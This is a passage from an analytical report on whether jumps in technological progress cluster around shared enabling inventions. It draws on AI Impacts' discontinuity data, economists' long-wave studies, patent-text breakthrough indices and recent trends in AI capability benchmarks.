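A simple calculation shows how much the coverage of the record matters. It is our own illustration, not AI Impacts'. Suppose that one invention caused jumps in five measures within a few years, and that each measure had the same independent chance, *f*, of being in the record. If the record covers a share *f* of all measures, the chance that it catches two or more of the five is:

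P = 1 − (1 − f)⁵ − 5f(1 − f)⁴

At 20 percent coverage, the record would have a 33 percent chance of including none of the five jumps and a 41 percent chance of including exactly one. That leaves a 26 percent chance of including the two or more needed to show a cluster.

Now suppose that someone begins with even odds that such a cluster exists. If it does not exist, the record will show none. If it does exist, the record will still show none with probability 1 − P. After seeing none, the person should therefore put the probability that it exists at:

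(1 − P) ÷ (2 − P)

The last column of the table instead gives the chance of detecting at least one cluster if ten inventions had each caused one of this size.

| Share of measures covered | Chance of catching one cluster | Probability that it exists, after seeing none | Chance of catching at least one of ten clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 49% | 20% |
| 20% | 26% | 42% | 95% |
| 50% | 81% | 16% | Over 99% |

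At 5 percent coverage, the record would be weak evidence about whether discontinuities cluster. At 20 percent, it would probably miss a cluster if there were only one, but if there were ten, it would almost certainly show at least one. The original catalogue contains one possible cluster, the R-7 and the pellets, though the pellets may never have escaped Earth. AI Impacts' later study of manned altitude adds another, the R-7 and Gagarin's flight. If either pair is a real cluster, then clusters do occur, but we still don't know how often.

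The chance of catching a cluster depends on what share of the measures that jumped got into the record, and nobody knows that share. Thirty-eight trends must be a tiny share of everything that people could measure, and at 1 percent coverage the chance of catching a given cluster is about one in a thousand. But coverage of the measures that jumped could be many times higher, because people suggested trends in which they suspected jumps.

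If people who know about an invention tend to suggest several of its effects, the assumption of independence fails and the chance of catching a cluster is higher. But the record can also include a trend and miss its jump. If that happened half the time, 20 percent coverage would be equivalent to 10 percent, and the chance of catching a cluster would drop from 26 percent to 8 percent.

### How a recorded trend can hide a jump

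The ten-year bar is the clearest reason a jump might not register, because it rises when a trend speeds up, as the airspeed record did. Light intensity is an extreme case. At the pace it reached after the first laser, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, so a new laser would have had to be about a billion times as intense as expected to count. An invention that sped up several fields could therefore make later jumps in all of them almost impossible to record. A bar based on the usual step size in each trend would avoid this, and Grace lists the distribution of step sizes as a question for later work.

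An invention that made work cheaper or safer in several fields, without setting records for size or speed, would also have been easy to miss in this record. AI Impacts classed 16 of its 38 trends as "product features", meaning qualities such as a ship's size that are useful but not the product's whole purpose. These 16 trends contain 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Only three trends came close to measuring the overall value of an activity, including its costs. None of the three had a discontinuity, but Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure.

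Penicillin may be an example. Grace reports that it does not seem to have been much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, provided that patients took the treatment. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant. The researchers had no ready figures for the total burden of treatment, so they could judge it only roughly. They saw no clear jump there either, because treatment had already been improving quickly. Not long before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

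A broad record can miss changes that a narrower one would show. Grace expects the top speed of Volkswagens to be jumpier than the top speed of all cars, although she is not sure. An invention could transform the second-best machine in several fields without affecting the records until those machines overtook the leaders. A broad record can also produce a jump that a narrow one would not. For example, the pellets of 1957 would have been less surprising on a trend that included only liquid-fuel rockets.

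Some of the most important inventions create abilities that nobody had measured before, so there is no earlier trend against which to measure a jump. An invention that opened five new fields at once could therefore add no discontinuities to the record.

The recorded dates could also hide clusters. AI Impacts dates a jump by when the record changed, which can be decades after the invention, as with the laser and the jet engine. When its researchers knew only that some progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they entered it under 2015. Two jumps that both happened in 2010 could therefore appear five years apart if one had precise data and the other did not. The data points for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, so no jump there can be placed within a ten-year window.

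### Reasons to expect that clusters would have turned up

Two features of the search would have made clusters easier to find. The suggestions included many famous inventions, and a famous invention is more likely than an obscure one to have changed several fields. The researchers also weren't limited to suggested jumps, and Grace writes that they found many discontinuities where they weren't necessarily looking for them. If one invention had made trends jump across the economy, some of these accidental finds should have been traceable to it.

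Several celebrated inventions also failed to produce a robust jump even in the fields that they are best known for changing:

- **The cotton gin.** American cotton production was growing as fast before Whitney's machine as after it, and people went on using other methods of ginning for at least sixty years.
- **The printing press.** The real price of books in England fell sharply after its invention, but a fall of similar size had happened not long before, reportedly because paper replaced parchment.
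- **The Haber process.** This method of making ammonia for fertiliser cut the energy needed to fix nitrogen by about 60 percent compared with a method eight years older. But that older method had itself improved on one from two years earlier by at least 50 percent. AI Impacts first counted this as no discontinuity, then withdrew the verdict while it looked into a problem with the data.

A later study, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, relies heavily on cases from the same project. It treats penicillin and the Haber process as advances that turned out not to be discontinuities, so not all of the project's cases were confirmed jumps.

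These results are a good reason to start with less than even odds of clustering. If a famous invention often produces no clear jump in its main field, jumps in five fields must be unusual. But the researchers did not test these inventions for clusters. For instance, they measured penicillin's effects only on syphilis, not on pneumonia or infected wounds.

Fewer jumps per invention would also make existing clusters harder to find. If an invention caused just two jumps, a record with 20 percent coverage would include both only 4 percent of the time. The famous inventions are therefore a reason to expect fewer clusters, but they don't make the record any better at detecting them.

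### A survey that did not start from jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere discusses the problem of selection in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He had heard about the *Great Eastern* because its size was surprising, and he warned that such a case is weak evidence of how common jumps are. He suggested working through lists of the branches of engineering and science instead.

In the same study, Sempere looked at the time needed to travel around the world, which AI Impacts had not tracked. He found that Gagarin's flight was 27.5 years ahead of the trend if each halving of the time counts equally, and only one year ahead if each hour saved counts equally. This does not strengthen the case for a cluster with the R-7, because aeroplanes had held both records beforehand. But it is another reason to think that the catalogue left out measures that rockets changed.

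Sempere later took a more neutral sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their discontinuities. He read a little about each one, mostly its Wikipedia article, and judged whether it had a plausible discontinuity and how big the discontinuity was. He did not require a series of measurements, so he could include developments that AI Impacts would have had to drop.

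He concluded that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24 percent of the technologies), although one of them, the transistor, was only a "maybe". He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity. That would be four technologies, or 8 percent, compared with 32 percent of the trends in AI Impacts' own sample.

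Sempere's findings depend on his own quick reading, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. Some of his explanations were also doubtful. He suggested that European printing advanced suddenly because the Chinese had already developed printing for a more difficult script, but accepted that this was probably wrong after a reader objected that Europeans had developed it independently.

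One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that the two percentages describe different stages of selection. AI Impacts began with technologies that someone had thought might be discontinuous, checked them briefly, and then collected data on the promising ones. Its 32 percent is the share of trends at that last stage that had a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24 percent is closer to the share of all technologies that would have reached that stage. On this reading, the two figures should be multiplied, which gives about 8 percent, in line with Sempere's guess.

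The researcher also compared the two lists, which had eight technologies in common. Sempere had judged seven of those to have plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That is a higher rate than 32 percent, but the researcher noted that many of Sempere's categories were broad. A field such as robotics contains many trends, and at least one of them is likely to jump even if jumps are rare.

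Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to show much. If the true rate were 32 percent, finding two jumps among eight technologies would be about as likely as finding three. He also split his own sample into broad and narrow fields and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each.

The exchange was about how often jumps happen, not whether they cluster, but Sempere's notes contain some hints about shared causes. He attributed one jump in radio to transistors replacing vacuum tubes, which made radios much cheaper, and he also listed the transistor itself. That entry refers to the MOSFET, a type of transistor that dates from 1959 and is used in modern chips. If measurements confirmed both jumps, they could form a cluster. But a critic pointed to data showing that the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew at practically the same rate before and after 1959. Sempere also listed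 rockets and spaceflight, but these overlap too much to count as independent fields without separate measures.

His survey is a better guide than AI Impacts' catalogue to what share of technologies have jumps at all. Like the catalogue, it considers technologies one at a time, which limits what it can show about clusters. It also doesn't specify the measures, and often not the dates.

### Designing a better test

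A study of clusters would need to start with inventions, not jumps. It could work as follows:

1. **Sample the inventions.** Researchers draw them at random from a list that nobody compiled with jumps in mind, and keep every invention drawn, including obscure ones.
2. **List the dependent measures.** For each invention, engineers and historians name about five measures in separate fields that it should have affected. They apply the twenty-year rule and publish their lists before anyone looks at the performance data.
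3. **Fix the scoring.** The researchers decide in advance how large a jump must be, compared with the usual steps in its trend. They also set a rule for growth-rate changes, such as a doubling of the average rate between the ten years before a date and the ten years after.
4. **Score without knowing the invention.** The people who examine each series know neither which invention it belongs to nor when that invention appeared.
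5. **Make a comparison.** The researchers score similar measures from the same years that do not depend on the invention. If a war or an investment boom caused the bunching, these measures should bunch as well.

The list for the first step is hard to choose because famous inventions are often famous for what they later changed. Patents would provide a wider choice. Park and Magee (2019), in *Quantitative Identification of Technological Discontinuities*, developed four ways to find sharp breaks in the network of citations between patents, and tested them on magnetic storage patents. Such methods can identify unusual inventions without performance data. But a method that relies on citations from later patents will favour inventions that proved influential, so a random draw from all patents in a field would be safer.

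For the practical electric generator, which appeared in the 1870s, historians taking the second step might list the cost of aluminium, the cost of lighting a room and the speed of city trams. Aluminium looks promising because AI Impacts reports that its price fell from $8 to $0.58 a pound between 1887 and 1895, shortly after a new electrical process for making it was patented. But AI Impacts also warns that its sources conflict badly, perhaps by orders of magnitude. The generator also could not count as evidence if someone had picked it because electricity is famous for changing many fields at once.

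The study would have to cover many inventions. AI Impacts found about one large, robust discontinuity per trend every thousand years, or a 1 percent chance per decade. Including smaller jumps and growth-rate changes would raise that figure, so suppose each measure has a 5 percent chance of showing a change in a given decade. Two or more of an invention's five measures would then change in the same decade by chance about 2 percent of the time, producing about two false clusters among 100 inventions. If one invention in ten really did cause a cluster, the total would be about twelve, which is clearly higher. With only 20 inventions, the expected total would be about half a cluster by chance alone and two or three with the real effect, a difference that chance could easily hide.

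A hundred inventions with five measures each would require 500 series, about thirteen times as many as AI Impacts assembled. The researchers would also have to fix the time window in advance. If they looked for a cluster in any of the five decades after an invention, to allow for uses that took longer to develop, they should expect about eleven false clusters instead of two. The real clusters would raise the total only to about twenty.

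Many of the 500 series would have no usable data. But the researchers would know how many of the listed measures they had been able to check, so they could calculate the chance of having missed a cluster. A small pilot could show whether the full study is practical. For example, it could list five measures each for fission, the laser and the jet engine, and check how many have records good enough to date a change to within ten years. Those inventions are too well known to give a fair estimate of how common clusters are, but if even they lack the data, a random sample of inventions will probably have even less.

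## Do lists of inventions compiled in other ways show bunching?

Major innovations have arrived somewhat more unevenly from year to year than random timing would explain. Economists disagree about whether they also come in longer waves, and none of their tests shows that the innovations in a busy period depended on the same invention. Their lists are a useful comparison with AI Impacts' catalogue because the compilers chose innovations for their importance rather than for sudden jumps in performance.

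The dispute goes back to *Business Cycles* (1939), in which the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that industrial economies grow in waves of about fifty years, and that radical innovations start the new industries behind each upswing. The economist Simon Kuznets replied in 1940 that Schumpeter had not shown that such innovations bunch in time, or explained why they should.

According to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, Schumpeter's theory did not require radical innovations to bunch, because a single sufficiently radical one could drive an upswing by attracting a swarm of imitators and improvements. Later economists mostly tested a different claim, that unrelated radical innovations tend to arrive together. They call any such group a cluster, but "bunch" is a better word here because unrelated innovations have no enabling invention in common.

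### Mensch's depressions

The best-known version of the claim comes from the German economist Gerhard Mensch, who argued in *Stalemate in Technology* (1975) that basic innovations, the kind that create new industries, bunch in the depths of depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. In his account, firms have little reason to risk money on radically new products while existing ones are profitable, but when profits fall, they turn to inventions they had neglected.

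Mensch distinguished an invention from its first successful commercial use, which he called an innovation, and found that inventions were spread more randomly over time than innovations. If he was right, falling profits caused innovations to bunch, so inventions from different fields and decades could have reached the market together without having anything technical in common.

In 1981, John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete questioned how he had selected and dated his innovations. They also objected to his main source, a 1958 collection of case histories by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, because it was not meant to be a representative sample and dealt more with inventions than with innovations.

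The inventions on all such lists are hard to date. *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) gives the example of the steamship, which one compiler might date from the first commercially successful vessel and another from the first Atlantic crossing. Those events were more than ten years apart, so the choice between them could create or remove a bunch.

By 1983 Clark and his colleagues accepted that innovations might have bunched in certain periods, but they gave more weight to scientific advances and institutional change as causes than to depressions. In the twentieth-century chemical industry they found groups of basic inventions and innovations that led to the growth of new industries. Innovations within one industry are more likely to be technically related than those on Mensch's list, but they need not depend on the same invention.

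### Kleinknecht's waves

In 1986 Solomos Solomou tested Mensch's claim by checking whether the average number of innovations per year was higher in the periods Mensch had identified as busy than in the periods between them. Solomou concluded that the lists were compatible with random shocks. He also objected that the lists gave equal weight to innovations of very different importance.

Kleinknecht replied that Solomou had used the wrong periods. He agreed that the lists showed no narrow bunches in the depths of depressions, but thought they contained broader waves, each beginning 10 to 15 years before an economic upswing.

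To reduce the effect of any one compiler's judgement, he combined three lists, containing 133, 158 and 170 innovations. He counted each innovation once for every list that included it. The lists were not fully independent, because Mensch's was the earliest and the other compilers knew it.

Kleinknecht then used a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the normal year-to-year variation, and found significant differences in the combined list. The table shows his results for the list by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth alone. The totals are calculated from his averages, and he counted each boundary year in both periods it separates.

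| Period | Kleinknecht's expectation | Innovations per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Low | 0.86 | 18 |
| 1881–1901 | High | 1.76 | 37 |
| 1901–1927 | Low | 0.81 | 22 |
| 1927–1962 | High | 1.44 | 52 |
| 1962–1972 | Low | 1.27 | 14 |

If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the first three changes would have had about a 2 percent chance of being this large in the expected direction. The last change was too small to distinguish from chance.

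Kleinknecht found a similar but weaker pattern in R. Baker's separate collection of about 1,000 breakthrough patents for 363 important items, such as the zip fastener. This support is limited because he tested only product patents, and he notes that process patents follow a different pattern. Before the mid-nineteenth century, he found only a steady increase, without waves.

Silverberg criticises these tests for three reasons. The t-test assumes a normal distribution, which describes small whole numbers poorly. The number of recorded innovations also rises over time. And anyone who divides a series into periods may pick out stretches that were high or low by chance.

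The choice of distribution does not seem to explain the results in the table. If events occurred randomly at a constant rate, the chance of a rise as large as the one after 1881 would be less than 1 percent. The long-run increase does not explain the results either. Silverberg estimates it at between half a percent and 1 percent a year, which would raise the rate by at most about 22 percent between the first two periods, but the recorded rate doubled and then fell by half.

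The choice of periods is a more serious problem. Kleinknecht took his dates from economic growth and moved them back 12 years, a lead he seems to have inferred from the innovations themselves. Leads of 10 and 15 years gave similar results, but with so few waves on record, someone free to choose the lead has a good chance of finding one that fits.

### What survived in "Breaking the waves"

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tried to settle the question by defining several kinds of clustering before testing for any. They built a new series from the lists by Haustein and Neuwirth and by Jacob van Duijn. De Groot and Franses (2005) explain in *Cycles in basic innovations* that the series counts innovations that appear on both lists only once, and uses the earlier date where the lists disagree. It covers 213 years, from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight innovations a year.

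This kind of test must count each innovation only once. Counting every innovation three times would triple the mean but increase the variance ninefold. The ratio of variance to mean would then triple, so even random dates would look bunched.

#### The Poisson model

The tests start from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a year when they happen independently. If the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly *j* events is:

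P(j) = μʲ e^(−μ) ÷ j!

The mean and the variance both equal μ. Poisson regression allows μ to change over time, for example along a curved trend:

ln μₜ = a + bt + ct²

Here *t* is the year, and the regression estimates *a*, *b* and *c*. Without a trend of this kind, a series that only grows would look clustered. De Groot and Franses estimate that the number of innovations grew by about 1.05 percent a year, which implies an increase from roughly 0.3 a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. That growth alone would make the variance about 1.4 times the mean, even if the innovations were independent of one another.

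#### Allowing for extra variation

The negative binomial model adds a further source of chance by letting the underlying rate vary randomly around the trend from year to year. The variance becomes:

variance = μ + αμ²

The model reduces to the Poisson model when α is zero, and the series is overdispersed when α is above zero. Suppose the trend predicts two innovations in a certain year. With α at zero, the chance of five or more is about 5 percent and the chance of none is about 14 percent. With α at 0.25, those chances rise to about 9 and 20 percent.

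Silverberg and Verspagen found that a negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better than a Poisson model, even one with a more complicated trend. The counts therefore varied more than a Poisson model predicts, even after they allowed for growth.

Overdispersion was the weakest form of clustering they considered. They also tested whether clustering persisted into later years and whether it recurred at regular intervals, and found neither. The working-paper version, *Breaking the Waves* (2000), concludes that those who attributed long economic waves to clusters of innovations "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

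The extra variation may also be small. Kleinknecht's printed figures for the Haustein and Neuwirth list imply a variance about 1.3 times the mean for 1861 to 1972, and growth of 1 percent a year would alone produce a ratio of about 1.1.

Some of that excess could come from how people compiled the lists. If they rounded uncertain dates to years such as 1850 or 1900, those years would look busier than they were. Kleinknecht noticed that different lists often describe the same innovation differently. Any duplicates left in the combined series would usually have similar dates and would add false bunching.

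The lack of persistence is more relevant to enabling inventions than the overdispersion, because an important new invention would probably lead to others over several years, not just in the year it appeared. Silverberg describes the clustering as purely random, with no sign of such knock-on effects.

But a few related innovations could easily go unnoticed in a count of all innovations. For 1950, de Groot and Franses estimated a trend of about two innovations a year. A decade at that rate would have 21 on average, and the total would typically vary by four or five by chance. If one invention led to five more innovations in that decade, the total would still be within the normal range. The test is therefore evidence against large knock-on effects across the economy, but it is little help in judging whether a single invention sometimes produces a handful of related innovations.

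#### Cycles in the same series

De Groot and Franses reached a different conclusion from the same data. They reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years and argued that the combined cycles show that innovations cluster.

They found these cycles by running 66 regressions, each with a different cycle length, and keeping the lengths that fitted best. When they put the five cycles in one model, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The other three were, but their significance is overstated because they were chosen for their fit from 66 candidates. They also assumed Poisson variation, so their model did not allow for the overdispersion that Silverberg and Verspagen had found.

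The data cover only three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle. Its relationship with the economy also reversed. Low points in the economy coincided with low points in innovation until about 1850, but with high points in innovation from 1883. De Groot and Franses call this reversal surprising, and it is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism that operated throughout.

Even a real long wave in the economy would not be evidence that innovations bunched. In a model that Silverberg built with Doris Lehnert, innovations arrive randomly at a constant average rate and then take decades to spread. The simulated economy still fluctuates strongly over periods of 40 to 60 years.

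There is also a statistical reason why researchers keep finding cycles of that length. Silverberg (2005) argues in *When is a Wave a Wave?* that economic output fluctuates over periods of every length, and that the longest fluctuations are the strongest. In such data, the most prominent cycle is about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists usually had 100 to 150 years of statistics, so they tended to find cycles of 50 or 60 years.

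### Breakthrough patents

Patents provide far more data than lists of famous innovations, and nobody has to decide from memory which patents mattered. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) uses the text of American patents to build an index of breakthroughs that starts in 1840.

Researchers more often judge a patent by how many later patents cite it. This method works poorly for older inventions, according to the American Economic Association, because the US patent office did not record citations consistently until after 1947. Citations also depend on which related patents an inventor or examiner knows about and chooses to mention.

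Kelly and colleagues instead looked for patents whose text was unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. An early telephone patent, for instance, might describe parts and functions that few earlier patents had mentioned but many later ones would. A patent unlike any before or after it would be unusual but not influential, and one similar to both earlier and later patents would be typical of its field rather than a breakthrough.

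Kellogg Insight's *How Much Does Innovation Drive Economic Growth?* describes how researchers classed the patents with the most extreme scores as breakthroughs. They could then count the breakthroughs filed each year to estimate how much major innovation had taken place.

The index has three main waves:

- **The 1880s**, with advances in electricity and transportation.
- **The 1920s and 1930s**, with advances in chemicals and electricity.
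- **The period since the 1980s**, with advances in computers and communication.

These dates partly agree with Kleinknecht's. The patent wave of the 1880s falls at the start of the period of frequent innovation he found from 1881 to 1901. He also predicted in 1987 that radical innovations would surge in the 1980s and 1990s, which fits the most recent wave. The dates agree less well in between, because Kleinknecht found a low rate of innovation for most of the 1920s and a high rate throughout the 1940s and 1950s.

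The index is better evidence for long periods of unusual activity than for short bunches. A ten- or twenty-year wave can contain thousands of unrelated patents. Changes in patent law or in how readily firms apply for patents could also affect the number of breakthroughs, although they would not by themselves make one patent's text more influential than another's.

The choice of text method also matters. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) tests several measures of patent similarity against the judgements of experts and non-experts. Scores from recent language models matched these judgements much better than scores from TF-IDF, an older method that gives more weight to words that are rare across a collection. The index by Kelly and colleagues uses a variant of TF-IDF. A newer model might therefore identify different patents as breakthroughs, though the broad waves could remain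 if the errors were similar in every period.

#### Do the waves share an invention?

The computer and communication wave is the best candidate for a cluster around a shared enabling invention. Both fields relied on the integrated circuit, which combines many electronic components on one chip, and probably could not have developed similarly without it. Engineers first made one in 1958, recently enough for it to qualify as an enabling invention. But it was more than twenty years old when the wave began, and the wave has lasted for decades. To find a cluster, someone would have to identify particular advances in separate fields that needed the chip and came within ten years of each other.

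Electricity contributed to both of the earlier waves, but they did not necessarily have the same cause. The practical generator dates from the 1870s, so it could be a recent shared invention behind some patents of the 1880s. By the 1930s it was about sixty years old. It also had no obvious connection with many of the advances in transportation or chemicals.

The names of the fields are not enough to show whether advances depended on the same enabling invention. An electric tram and an electric lamp might both have needed a better generator, while a new railway brake and a new telegraph might have had nothing in common. The researchers' index counts all such advances the same way.

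### Dependence between technologies

Related innovations might bunch even if innovations in general do not. Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions, suggested in 1983 that long waves come from systems of interrelated technologies rather than isolated innovations. Silverberg considers this a better formulation of Schumpeter's idea. His examples are the electrical innovations from the 1870s to 1900 and the electronic ones from the late 1930s to the 1970s.

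These systems are closer to clusters than Mensch's bunches are, because their parts clearly depended on each other. But they developed over about thirty or forty years, and the electronic system involved valves, then transistors, then integrated circuits. Many advances within such a system would not meet the definition of a cluster, because they would be too far apart in time or depend on different inventions.

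Silverberg and Verspagen modeled how one discovery could lead to several others, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how separate points join into connected paths. Each square in the model's grid is a possible technology. Researchers may discover how to make a technology work in principle, but it becomes useful only when a chain of other discoveries connects it to existing technology.

A single discovery can supply the last thing that several inventions need. Suppose engineers have designed an aircraft, a pump and a generator that all need an alloy able to withstand great heat. All three become practical only when someone makes the alloy. If each then set a record in its own field, the alloy would have produced a cluster.

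In the model, innovations bunch both in time and among neighbouring technologies, without an economic depression or regular cycle causing it. The bunching is stronger for more radical innovations. Silverberg thinks this may explain why the total number of patents changes fairly smoothly while lists of radical innovations are much more uneven. The model also produces many small innovations and a few very large ones, as researchers find in real data.

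The model shows that clusters could arise without coordination, but we can't learn from a simulation how often they have. The effect also depends on how many technologies need the same missing part, and the thresholds described earlier would weaken it. If the aircraft still needed a lighter engine and the generator a cheaper magnet, the three records might come decades apart despite the new alloy.

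The text method used by Kelly and colleagues could help find candidates for the kind of test outlined earlier, which starts from inventions. For each breakthrough patent, researchers could identify later patents with similar text, then see how many fields they came from and how soon they followed.

Similar text would not prove that one invention depends on another, since two inventors might describe the same problem in similar words without using each other's work. Engineers would still have to apply the twenty-year rule to each pair.

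### Why a busy period need not contain performance jumps

Even clear bunching of innovations would not show that performance jumped, because counting them shows when each one appeared, not how much better it was than what came before. An unweighted list, for example, would count nuclear weapons and the zip fastener once each.

An innovation list would also date the laser and the jet engine to their introduction, years before some of their largest effects on performance. It could reasonably omit the *Great Eastern*, which set its record mainly by scaling up familiar methods.

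Patent scores also measure something other than jumps in performance. Kelly and colleagues score a patent highly if its text was new and later patents resembled it. The invention might have improved a product only slightly, or made it cheaper without setting any record. A large advance in performance could also come from many modest patents, none of which would count as a breakthrough.

AI Impacts' robust events show little sign of clustering in the periods when Kleinknecht expected more innovation. Nine of the events fall within his periods from 1861 to 1962, six in those when he expected more innovation and three in the others. The periods when he expected more were slightly longer in total, so about five of the nine would fall in them by chance, and six or more would do so about a third of the time.

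The breakthrough patents do not match the jumps closely either. The 1920s were part of a major patent wave, but AI Impacts' list has no events of any kind in that decade. The 1940s have the most events of any decade since 1900 but are not part of a named wave. Some of this mismatch probably comes from AI Impacts' choice of trends. It tracked few measures that new chemicals or electrical equipment would have improved, so it could have missed most of the jumps that 1920s inventions produced.

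## Is AI a single invention that moves many measures at once?

New AI models tend to improve on many tests at once, and this improvement sped up in 2024. But the change was mainly in the growth rate, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics and programming. Finished work seems to have increased much less than test scores.

Whether jumps cluster affects how much we can learn from AI Impacts' record about the chance of a jump in AI. Suppose we follow 100 trends, each with a 1 percent chance of a large, robust jump per decade, which is the rate the record implies. If the trends jump independently, we should expect about one jump per decade, and the chance of ten or more in a given decade is less than one in a million. If a single invention moves all of them, then on average 99 decades in every 100 will have no jumps and one will have 100. The rate per trend is the same in both cases,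 so we can't use it to work out how many trends might jump together.

### The argument from generality

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that because large jumps are rare in technology, anyone who expects one from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, needs a reason to think AGI is different. AI Impacts considered eleven possible reasons and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

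Three of these reasons could apply to many measures at once. Intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring rapid progress on everything that needs intelligence. AI Impacts replied that people have discovered many simple things before, but jumps are still rare.

AI might also suddenly become valuable in many jobs when it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. AI Impacts answered that people vary in skill and a machine's advantage varies by task, so there is no single point at which AI overtakes everyone.

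The third reason is that a machine must meet a minimum standard on every skill a job requires before it can replace a worker, and by then it may be far better than people at some of those skills. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people can often use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. It accepted that this doesn't work for every skill, since a driver can't use a computer's speed while steering by hand.

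The objection from generality is that relying on the low base rate assumes too much independence between trends. If one advance improved reasoning in general, it could speed up programming, drug design and legal research in the same year. Such an advance could be very rare and still affect more trends than all the isolated jumps of the previous century.

Earlier inventions with many uses, such as the laser and the jet engine, affected different measures decades apart, but AI may be improving too quickly for its uses to be that far apart. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In the simple threshold model described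 earlier, at the newer rate, a use that needs one-hour tasks and another that needs forty-hour tasks would arrive about 1.6 years apart.

Adoption depends on more than task length. A hospital and a software company could get access to the same model on the same day and still adopt it years apart because of regulation, missing data or the consequences of mistakes. AI Impacts also points out that a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse, so being easy to copy does not by itself create a jump.

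The two AI trends in the original record showed no robust jump, but they can't settle whether AI moves many measures at once, because AlexNet and the chess programs were specialised systems that researchers measured on one task each. Grace noted that two trends were not many, and left open whether AI trends behave like others. Systems that a single company can use for mathematics, programming and office work are a better test of generality.

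### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. Its fitted rates are 8.3 points a year before the change and 15.5 afterwards, an increase closer to 85 percent. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 90 percent interval for the new rate runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

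The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to favor whatever led to good results. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

September is five months too late to explain a change in April, and Epoch's 90 percent interval for the date of the change ends on 19 August. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar problem in METR's data, where the faster trend seemed to start in February or March 2024. Epoch dated the change in METR's data to October, so estimates based on the same measure differ by more than six months.

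The early date may come from the way Epoch fitted the trend, using two straight lines that had to meet and so could not show a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve and allowed reasoning models to have a separate line. The separate line fitted best overall on the three measures that had sped up. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast as that of other models.

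We can check whether a step would produce the early date. In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, the line for reasoning models rises by about 14.2 points a year and the line for other models by about 6.4. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the lines stood at 137.3 and 132.6. If we extend both backwards, they meet this long before the release:

(137.3 − 132.6) ÷ (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

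The two lines would then meet in February 2024. If the lines are forced to join, the bend falls early in that year even if nothing changed until September, so the date is weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

But reasoning models combine several changes rather than a single invention. Epoch AI lists three that happened within the same few months: heavier use of reinforcement learning, written reasoning, and more computing power spent on each answer. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes part of the gain to longer thinking when the model is in use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, writes 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking on.

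If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should have sped up most where computers can easily check the answers. The evidence so far fits this, since the three measures that accelerated (Epoch's general index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index) all concentrate on mathematics and programming. They also overlap, because Epoch's index includes mathematics tests.

An index based on WeirdML, another programming test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The reinforcement learning explanation is plausible, but it suggests an invention that strongly affects some kinds of work rather than affecting all kinds equally.

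#### Would it count as a jump?

By AI Impacts' standard, the 2024 change was far too small to be a discontinuity. The 4.7-point step equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. By June 2026, after almost two years of faster growth, the best model was about three years ahead of the older trend.

A ten-year lead would have required 64 points, but the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was only 36. As with airspeed, faster progress makes a ten-year lead much harder to achieve.

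The twenty-year rule has the same problem. If non-reasoning models had kept improving at the old pace, they would have reached the June 2026 score by 2029, so reasoning models were not necessary under the rule. The acceleration therefore fails this report's definition of a cluster, but that is weak evidence about how much it mattered to someone who had to prepare in 2024 for the 2026 models.

The faster growth may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of developers' computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. Epoch's data showed no clear slowdown up to June 2026.

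### Scores that rise together

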